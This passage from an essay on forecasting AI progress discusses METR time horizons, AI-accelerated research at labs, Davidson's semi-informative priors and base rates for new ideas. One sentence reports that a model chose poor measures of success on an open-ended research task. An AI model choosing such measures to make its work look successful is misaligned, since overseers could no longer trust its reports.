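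Another concern is that some kinds of work may not follow this trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgment. When models designed new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is much easier when software can check the answer, so progress on checkable tasks may be well ahead of progress on tasks that need judgment.

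### Why scores near zero mislead

Many benchmarks report only the percentage of tasks solved, and extending those scores in a straight line can give badly wrong forecasts. Suppose the odds of success, meaning successes per failure, triple every year. A system that starts at 1 percent scores 3 percent after one year, then 8, 21, 45, 71 and 88 percent. A straight line through the first two scores reaches 88 percent more than forty years after the second score, but the system reaches it in five.

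On this scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, because each roughly doubles the odds. ARC-AGI-3 is a real example. The best official score rose by 7 points between March and July 2026 and by 55 points between July and September. Measured by the odds, the two steps were similar, with a 16-fold increase followed by a 20-fold one. (The second took half as long, so progress did speed up, but by much less than the raw scores suggest.)

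Low scores are also noisy, and a score of zero is even less informative, because the approach could be one small improvement away from success or could never work.

Odds may not be the right scale either. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but we need to know how much better to answer questions such as whether progress is exponential or slowing down. Time horizons seem to have this problem too, even though hours are real units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both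 are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to regular, which is reassuring for the calculations here, but few tasks in the data are close to a month long.

### Tasks that AI cannot do at all

There is hardly any measured trend to extend for robots that do ordinary housework or models that learn a job over six months. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard, but badly for tasks it can't do yet. People who extrapolate from present abilities tend to imagine the same kind of AI, only better and cheaper.

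Erdil's examples are persuasive. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could set out as rules, just as deep learning was making that untrue. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do mentioned neither programming nor mathematics, two of its most important uses by 2025. More recently, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that language models could affect (20 percent) by the share of that work he assumed would be worth automating (23 percent) and the saving on each task (about 15 percent). Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for better language models, but it leaves out everything that AI will become able to do during those ten years.

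Erdil prefers to start from the human brain, which shows that the tasks are possible and gives a rough idea of what they require. At the usual estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, thirty years of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Developers already have enough computing power for that, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, while AI developers have so far used perhaps 10³⁰. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 powers of ten between those figures, and developers multiply their total by 1,000 by 2030, they will cover three of the 15. That gives them a 20 percent chance of finding such an algorithm by then, which Erdil halves to allow for errors in the model. Another thousandfold increase by 2046 would raise the chance to 40 percent by the same method, or 20 percent after halving.

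These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, which has little evidence behind it. Erdil also thinks the estimate is too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The estimate is still useful as a check on anyone who treats the lack of a trend as evidence that a limit will last.

### What went wrong with biological anchors

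Cotra had worked out a much fuller version of this approach in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which became known as biological anchors. Cotra used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI model with the methods of 2020. The estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, the computing in one human childhood and youth, to about 10⁴¹, all the computing that nervous systems had done during evolution. Cotra weighted the comparisons, projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, algorithms improve and spending rise, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Two years later Cotra revised the median to about 2040.

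The anchors turned out to be little help. Leading models passed the lowest one by about 2023 without transforming the economy, and the highest is still far out of reach. The two were 17 powers of ten apart, so the result depended largely on how much weight each anchor got.

The report's more instructive mistake was to assume that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated that for language models, the computing needed had halved about every eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years makes training 4 times as efficient, while halving every eight months makes it about 180 times as efficient. So a method meant to avoid extrapolating from present AI still depended on an extrapolation that was too slow.

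### Past ideas are already in the trend

METR's record runs from 2019 to 2026. In that period, developers learned to train models to follow instructions, to reason in writing before answering, and to improve by trial and error on problems that software can check. These advances all contributed to the growth of the time horizon, so anyone who extends the curve is assuming that advances of similar size will continue at about the same rate. Raising the forecast further for "possible breakthroughs" would count them twice, unless the forecaster means breakthroughs larger than any in the record.

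The trend has sped up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Training models to reason, which began to produce large gains in late 2024, probably explains part of the change. If so, some of the recent speedup came from one idea and could fade once developers have got most of the gains available from it.

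A trend also reflects only the kinds of ideas that produced it. Between 2019 and 2026, developers introduced nothing that let a widely used model learn a job after its release, so the curve contains no information about how soon they will find a way to do this.

### What could slow it down

Much of the growth also came from increased spending on computing, which cannot keep rising at the same rate for twenty years. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training the leading models grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 and was on course to pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, training a single model would cost $80 billion in 2032 and more than $6 trillion in 2037, about a fifth of what the United States now produces in a year. Investors might pay $80 billion if AI were already earning a great deal, but almost certainly not $6 trillion.

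Supplies of electricity, chips and training text may run short sooner. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 developers could probably train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 required. Electricity and chips were the tightest constraints, because power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build. Epoch AI also expected developers to use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can partly replace it with model-generated text and with problems that software can check, though this works better for programming than for tasks like planning a wedding.

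A slowdown around 2030 would delay the dates in the table but might not push them beyond the twenty years. In the least favourable case, which starts from 12 minutes of real work and a doubling time of 7 months, AI would reach a working month in about mid-2032. If the doubling time tripled to 21 months at the end of 2030, that date would move to about mid-2035. A slowdown would matter much more for limits that are still far from being overcome in 2030.

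### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect faster progress is that AI now does much of the work of improving AI. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 with access to internal data. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

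The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

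Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence alone is weaker. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the case for a lasting change depends on Anthropic's internal models.

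Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall rate of progress requires far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms, and AI researchers speed up only the improvement of algorithms. If better algorithms used to supply half to two-thirds of the progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Finding them also takes experiments, which need computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so a 2.5-fold increase takes about six times as much labour and a threefold increase takes nine times as much. Easy discoveries also run out sooner. Cotra estimates that researchers would need to be roughly ten times as fast, each doing ten days of work per calendar day.

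Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which fits. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and a tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with agents at OpenAI that finish fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks. Either Anthropic is well ahead of OpenAI, or the speed-up comes from the many tasks that agents do well, or the estimate is too high. OpenAI was more cautious in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to lag behind those measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

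Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment. Yet in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The situation may have changed between the two statements, since the company released several models in those weeks. The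 October finding deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it rests on measurements.

### The AI Futures update

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecasts, mainly because of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Progress rose by 0.9 times the old rate, and AI accounts for four-fifths of that rise, which gives about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

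They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They define such a researcher as AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Three simple extrapolations support the first forecast. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives a date before the end of 2027. Extending the share of research work that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three rely on data about Anthropic over a short period, and an unusual year there would distort them all.

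The group also reran its model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7 times by November. The median date in those futures is February 2027. This is a standard way to update on new evidence, but it assumes that the model is basically right and only its settings were wrong. The model gave such a speed-up a 4 percent chance. If a forecaster had been 80 percent confident in the model, and thought the speed-up had a 20 percent chance if the model was wrong, seeing it happen should reduce that confidence to about 44 percent (0.032/(0.032 + 0.040)). Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why the model had failed and reached no firm conclusion, so its new dates are less reliable than its old ones seemed in August. The failure is not a reason to forecast slower progress, though, since progress was faster than the model predicted.

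METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks that software can check, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper bound on the model's abilities. However, the model chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

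Even full automation would not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, but as weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power, because automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Progress at twice the old rate has ruled out the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour almost useless, but a shortage could still appear later.

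Even if the acceleration stopped and research stayed at twice its old speed, the years to 2046 would contain about forty years of progress at the old rate. It is less clear how much of that progress would help with the remaining limits, since METR measured the doubling on well-specified tasks. A new learning algorithm is fairly easy to test on such tasks, so continual learning and sample efficiency could benefit early. Robots would probably benefit later, because people still have to build them and test them in real kitchens.

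## Base rates for something that has never happened

Forecasters have hardly any trend to extend for catastrophic forgetting (the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones). The usual alternative is a base rate, but the obvious calculation, dividing successes by years of trying, fails for a first-time event. If researchers have tried for 70 years without success, the rate is 0 in 70, and a forecast of zero would have been wrong for every invention the year before someone made it.

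### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to handle this problem when he asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow. He assumed that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a forecast about technology, a trial can be one year of research.

Random darts make the rule easy to derive. Throw one dart at a line that runs from 0 to 1, and let p be the point where it lands. Then throw another dart for each year, and call the year a success if its dart lands to the left of the first one, which happens with probability p. After n years of failure, the first dart is the leftmost of n + 1 darts. The next dart is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the new order, and it succeeds only if it takes the leftmost. The chance of success next year is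 therefore 1/(n + 2). By the same reasoning, the chance that all of the next m years fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of at least one success is

m / (n + m + 1)

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The field of AI dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, n is 70, and the chance that it arrives by the end of 2046 is 20/91, or 22 percent.

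Davidson made a similar estimate for 2036, starting from the end of 2020, and rejected it. With n = 0, the rule implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have given much lower odds. A forecast that starts out so optimistic is still too optimistic after 70 failures, though by a smaller margin.

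The early forecasts also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. If a trial is a month, the chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91 to 99 percent. (This has almost stopped mattering for AGI, because with 70 years of failures the twenty-year forecast is 22 percent in either unit.)

Laplace's rule implies that something that has lasted a long time has about an even chance of lasting as long again. In the shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson imagines someone applying this rule to a building that has stood for a month and expecting it to stand for about one more. We would expect it to stand much longer, because we have seen how long other buildings last.

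### Setting the chance for the first year

Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, using whatever is known about similar projects. If that chance is 1/(1 + b), the formula becomes

m / (n + m + b)

Laplace's rule is the case where b = 1. A larger b has the same effect as adding failures that the forecaster has already seen elsewhere. With n = 0 and m = b, the formula gives one half, so b is also the number of years within which the forecaster would have given an even chance of success before anybody started. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 therefore means an even chance within 299 years.

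The table gives the chance of success by the end of 2046, counting 70 failed years for AGI and 37 for catastrophic forgetting, which psychologists described in 1989.

| Chance in the first year | AGI | A cure for catastrophic forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 22% | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 13% |
| 1 in 300 | 5% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2% |

Using the shorter record of failure changes the estimate a lot under Laplace's rule but hardly at all in the bottom rows. Someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. If the yearly chance starts at 1 in 1,000, 70 years of failure reduce it only to 1 in 1,070. So a forecaster who cites those 70 years to justify a 2 percent chance of AGI is mistaken about the source of that number, which comes almost entirely from assuming at the outset that the work would take about a thousand years.

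The two columns can use different rows. If AGI requires solving forgetting, then solving forgetting is at least as likely as AGI, and it probably deserves a higher first-year chance because it is a much narrower goal. With a first-year chance of 1 in 50, the forecast for solving forgetting is 19 percent.

Another setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the yearly chance starts at 1 in 100, 100 failures reduce it to 1 in 200 with Davidson's usual choice and to 1 in 300 with the alternative he considers reasonable. With the same starting chance, switching to the alternative lowers the forecast for AGI by 2036 from 8.9 to 6.4 percent.

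### Counting effort instead of years

Because a year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and computing power than a year in the 1950s, Davidson also tried defining a trial by research effort. The number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4 percent a year, so he counted each 4 percent increase as one trial. By his preferred estimate, AI research was growing by 11 percent a year, which makes 2.75 trials a year. With a first-trial chance of 1 in 300, this raises the forecast for AGI by 2046 from 5 to 10 percent.

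Steady growth, whatever its rate, multiplies the past failures as well as the future attempts, so it cannot raise the forecast above 20/90, or 22 percent. The forecast can exceed that limit only if growth speeds up.

Growth in computing power did speed up. Here Davidson counted each 20 percent increase in the computing used for the largest AI system as one trial, starting from what one dollar would buy in 1956, which gives about 223 trials up to GPT-3 in 2020. His cautious scenario allowed for a further 2,200-fold increase by 2036, with spending on the largest training run reaching $100 million. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run has already used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. Poleg shows in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive run has cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

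The forecast for 2046 depends on how long this growth lasts. Epoch AI estimates that computing has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which amounts to nearly nine trials a year. If that continued for twenty years, the chance of AGI would be 24 percent, but the largest run would need almost 100 trillion times as much computing as today's. If developers instead reached 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030, which Epoch AI has judged feasible, and computing then doubled only every two and a half years, there would be 57 more trials by 2046. The chance of AGI would then be 9 percent.

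Davidson's own results, for AGI by 2036 as seen from the end of 2020, were as follows.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 4% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 20% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All three combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

To combine the versions of his model, Davidson weighted each by how plausible it seemed, then reduced the weight of those under which AGI before 2020 had been most likely. His central estimate also includes an initial 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible. It puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 20 percent, with a range from 5 to 35 percent. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent, mainly because fewer years would remain.

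### Testing the method on the 2019 list

Davidson had not checked how well the method would have predicted earlier technologies, and suggested trying it on developments that people in 1920 expected to be important. The nine obstacles on AI Impacts' 2019 list allow a rough test. If we assume researchers had been working on all of them since 1956, Laplace's rule would have given each a 10 percent chance (7/71) of being overcome in the seven years after 2019, so we would expect about one success. Assuming a first-year chance of 1 in 100 instead would have lowered each obstacle's chance to 4 percent. Seven of the nine were at least partly overcome in those seven years.

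This result overstates the method's error, since large pretrained models account for most of the seven and some of the verdicts are generous. But the method was still clearly too pessimistic, probably because the count started too early. Decades of failure with small computers and hand-written rules were weak evidence about what large neural networks would do. If the count starts in 2012, when deep learning first won the image-recognition contest, Laplace's rule gives each obstacle a 47 percent chance of being overcome and predicts that about four will be.

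Moving the start date to 2012 raises Laplace's forecast of AGI by 2046 from 22 to 57 percent, but the forecast with a first-year chance of 1 in 100 rises only from 11 to 15 percent. Davidson also considered a late start date, 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. Choosing 2012 risks hindsight bias, because we would not choose it if deep learning had failed.

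The forecast changes less than one might expect if we count trials from 5000 BC, when people arguably began trying to automate their work. Davidson weighted each year by how much technology advanced in it, so the years before 1956 add only 139 trials. With a first-trial chance of 1 in 100, they lower the forecast for 2046 from 11 to 6 percent.

### How long mathematical conjectures last

The best data for any of Davidson's reference classes concern mathematics. If AGI needs a deep insight, it may resemble a conjecture awaiting a proof. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed and settled them. The analysis includes unsolved conjectures, treating one open for 80 years as having lasted at least 80. Half the conjectures were settled within about 117 years, which implies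 a chance of about 1 in 170 a year, or 11 percent over twenty years.

A constant yearly chance fits the curve well, so a conjecture that had been open for two centuries was about as likely to be resolved in the next year as a new one. In Davidson's model, by contrast, each year without success lowers the chance. With a first-year chance of 1 in 170, the 70 years without success since 1956 bring his twenty-year forecast for AGI down to 8 percent.

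Bergal warns that the sample is biased. People may remember an old conjecture mainly because somebody proved it, which makes conjectures look easier than they are. They may also remember the hard ones best, which has the opposite effect.

A larger problem is that the rate has changed. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) puts the turning point in AI's mathematical ability in the summer of 2025. By August 2026, Quanta Magazine (2026) had reported ten new results from OpenAI's then unreleased Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Other AI systems had already solved important problems. If AI has made solutions ten times as frequent, the chance that a given conjecture is solved within twenty years rises from 11 to 69 percent. A forecaster could not have learned this from a record of conjectures up to 2020, and would have been badly wrong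 within six years by relying on one.

### Sudden jumps in technology

Another possible base rate is how often technology leaps ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) measured each jump by how many years early it came. If a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and suddenly gains 200 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The investigation examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead.

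The average was about 0.001 such jumps per trend per year, which gives a trend about a 2 percent chance of a jump over twenty years. This is probably too high for an ordinary trend, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

These figures are a poor guide to conceptual breakthroughs, though. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the Great Eastern, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, which seems to have depended more on an ambitious engineer than on a new idea. Deep learning was a breakthrough, but its first win in image recognition did not put error rates even ten years ahead of their trend, although that trend was based on only two years of earlier results. A new idea may only speed up later progress, which would not show up as a jump.

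The individual cases are more useful as a warning about supposed limits. Physicists understood a 1957 theory to rule out superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, at temperatures above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of material that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later they found another that did so above 90 kelvin. Anyone who took the theory to set a fundamental limit would have given the second discovery almost no chance.

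### Brooks's slow sciences

The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the history of science. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I* (2018), he compares human-level AI with problems that took generations. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. Controlled nuclear fusion had been "forty years away for well over sixty years". Chemistry took millennia to develop, even though people wanted to turn lead into gold. Brooks suspects that human-level AI is harder than any of these and will take hundreds of years.

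The examples show that talent, money and time do not guarantee quick success. But Brooks chose them because they were slow, and how long each took depends on the starting point chosen. Gravitational waves were detected 99 years after they were predicted, but only 48 years after Rainer Weiss sketched the method that was eventually used, in 1967.

Davidson's examples are of rapid progress. Physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, but the atomic bomb existed by 1945. Nobody had managed controlled powered flight before 1900, but people had walked on the Moon by 1969. Davidson admits that his list favours successes.

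In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks compares deep learning to the aeroplane and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Better aeroplanes would never have reached the Moon, because that took rockets, which work on different principles. Yet the first Moon landing came only 66 years after the first powered flight. Brooks can reply that engineers can now calculate how much energy it takes to leave the Earth, whereas nobody knows the equivalent for intelligence. That is a good reason to be uncertain about how long human-level intelligence will take, but it isn't a reason to expect centuries rather than decades.

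The two are closer than they sound when converted into Davidson's terms. If "hundreds of years" means an even chance within about 300 years of 1956, the first-year chance is roughly 1 in 300, which is Davidson's central value. That gives a 5 percent chance over the next twenty years. Davidson's results are higher mainly because he also counts the growth in researchers and computing.

### Why the choice of class decides the answer

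Any event belongs to many classes, and the records don't show which is the right one. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. Davidson derived first-year chances from his four classes, and the table shows what each chance implies for AGI by 2046, with each year counted as one trial.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | AGI by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a scientific field, optimistic reading | 1 in 50 | 14% |
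| The same, cautious reading | 1 in 300 | 5% |
| The same, lowest value Davidson could justify | 1 in 3,000 | 0.6% |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | At most 1 in 130 | At most 9% |
| Ambitious technologies under development in 2020 | At most 1 in 100 | At most 11% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 | 8% |

Even within the first class, the answers differ by a factor of more than twenty. Davidson trusts this class most, because AGI is an explicit goal of a well-funded field. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out most failures, and the size of the correction is a matter of judgment. The class of technologies under development in 2020 provides a different check, because if the same reasoning gave every ambitious project a high chance of success, it would predict far more breakthroughs per decade than actually happen.

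Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and teleportation. A forecaster who thinks AGI is like teleportation will get a tiny probability, and one who thinks it is like powered flight will get a large one, but both have mostly decided how hard AGI is before consulting any records. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a sympathetic explanation of the method, also stresses how much the conclusions depend on the choice of classes.

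### What a weak prior is still good for

Davidson offers these numbers as priors, probabilities to hold before looking at how good AI systems are and how fast they are improving. He thinks it is better to use a few imperfect reference classes as well as one can than to use none, partly because people who disagree can then see where they differ, for example on the starting date or the first-year chance.

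The method also makes extreme forecasts harder to defend. In Davidson's calculations, the failure to build AGI by 2020 tends to keep the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 15 percent, but does not by itself justify a figure below 5 percent. A forecast outside that range needs another reason, such as a late starting date or evidence about current systems.

Such evidence can outweigh the prior if it is strong enough. Suppose a forecaster thinks the progress of 2026 was ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2046 as in one where it doesn't. That raises a prior of 5 percent to 34 percent and a prior of 22 percent to 74 percent, so the choice of prior still matters a great deal. If the progress was a hundred times as likely, the same priors rise to 84 and 97 percent.

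The base rates leave out partial progress, and a small example comes from Brooks's 2018 essay. A program had captioned a photograph "A group of young people playing a game of Frisbee", and Brooks listed questions it could not answer, such as what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old can play. Today's chatbots answer such questions easily, but Davidson's formula counts the eight years in between only as eight more failures.

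Davidson accepts that the method has little use where progress can be measured, as with the number of transistors on a chip. METR's time horizons are a better basis for forecasting reliability on long tasks than any count of failed years. Catastrophic forgetting has no comparable record, so a starting figure of 6 to 34 percent is more useful there, despite the wide range.

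## Estimating when a missing idea will be found

Solving catastrophic forgetting might require only better engineering. If it requires a conceptual breakthrough, a well-known philosophical argument implies that nobody can forecast it, and a starting estimate of 6 to 34 percent would be meaningless.

### The argument that nobody can predict a new idea

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general version of the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book attacking theories, including Marxism, that claim to foresee the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces his outline: the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and no rational or scientific method can predict that growth, so nobody can predict the course of history. Popper thought the second step "convincing in itself", because if knowledge grows, we cannot already know what we will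 discover only later.

Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, one person tells another that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

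1. To predict a particular idea, a forecaster has to say what the idea is.
2. Anyone who can say what a radically new idea is already has it.
3. So nobody can predict a radically new idea before someone has it.
4. AI will overcome some of its limits only if someone has a radically new idea.
5. So nobody can predict when, or whether, AI will overcome those limits.

The first three steps are hard to fault. MacIntyre can accept that people often describe a machine long before anyone can build it, because once they have described it, the concept is no longer new and only the building remains. Julius Lilienfeld, for instance, applied for a patent on a kind of transistor in 1926, about two decades before Bell Labs made one that worked.

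Step 5 does not follow, because someone forecasting that a limit will be overcome only has to say what the missing idea would achieve, not what the idea is. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that people would one day find an easier way to move a boulder than dragging it, and his friend would have understood him without the concept of a wheel. Similarly, "a network that learns to add 2 without forgetting how to add 1" describes a result without describing the idea that would produce it.

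Popper said that his argument still allowed some social predictions, including predictions of what would happen under certain conditions. Mises Wire mentions a similar defence of Karl Marx, that he only pointed to tendencies and made no unconditional predictions. A forecaster who gives a probability also makes a weaker claim than the one Popper attacked.

Part of the argument still holds, however. Describing a job does not show that anything can do it. A perpetual motion machine is just as easy to describe, but it cannot be built. Forecasters also cannot examine a missing idea to see how much work is left, so their evidence about timing has to come mainly from how often researchers find what they are looking for.

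### Simultaneous discovery

Several people often have the same idea independently at about the same time, so its arrival cannot depend entirely on one person's genius. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. Ogburn and Thomas thought the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

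The sociologist Robert Merton developed this into a theory. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he suggested that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Two years earlier, he had proposed a stronger claim, that all discoveries are in principle multiple and the ones made only once are the exceptions that need explaining (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

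Merton also warned that historians usually record the scientists who solved a problem, but not how many others worked on it and failed. We therefore don't know how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely within a given time.

Estimates of how common multiple discovery is depend heavily on which ideas are counted. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examines about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person or team had described or seriously attempted something that could plausibly have worked, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. Some of those efforts may not have been independent, since it is often impossible to tell whether an inventor had heard about the others.

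Ordinary research has much less duplication. *How common is independent discovery?*, by Clancy, reviews surveys and publication records that suggest another team has a 2 to 3 percent chance of finishing a typical project first. If a scientist dropped such a project and others had a 2 to 3 percent chance of completing it each year, the chance that someone would do so within twenty years would be only 33 to 46 percent. For an important idea with a 10 percent chance each year, it would be 88 percent. The 10 percent is Clancy's illustration, not a measurement, but promising problems do attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

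A large and talented community can apparently miss an idea for a long time even when it could have found it. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

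Continual learning is an obvious and valuable target, so the chance of finding a solution should be closer to Clancy's 10 percent a year than to 2 percent, unless the solution depends on something that does not look important yet. For example, the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the core of backpropagation, the method that nearly all neural networks use to work out how to adjust their weights, in a 1970 thesis about rounding errors. Several people later reinvented it for neural networks, and it became famous only in 1986. The missing idea for continual learning may likewise already be in print, in which case the wait would depend on when someone notices it.

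### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits a nucleus and releases more neutrons, which then hit other nuclei. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses this story in *Human Compatible* (2019) to warn against assuming that human-level AI is far away because experts say so.

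According to a passage from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* quoted in *Existential risks*, Rutherford's forecast partly defeated itself because its confident pessimism helped provoke Szilard into looking for a way.

Szilard's idea was also only half of what nuclear power required. He still needed a nucleus that would release at least two neutrons when one hit it, and he did not know of any. He knew what the missing discovery had to do, but that did not tell him when it would come. As Ord (2022) describes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, physicists had been splitting uranium nuclei since 1934 but thought they were making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and had little influence. Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Within days, and before hearing the news, Szilard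 wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction.

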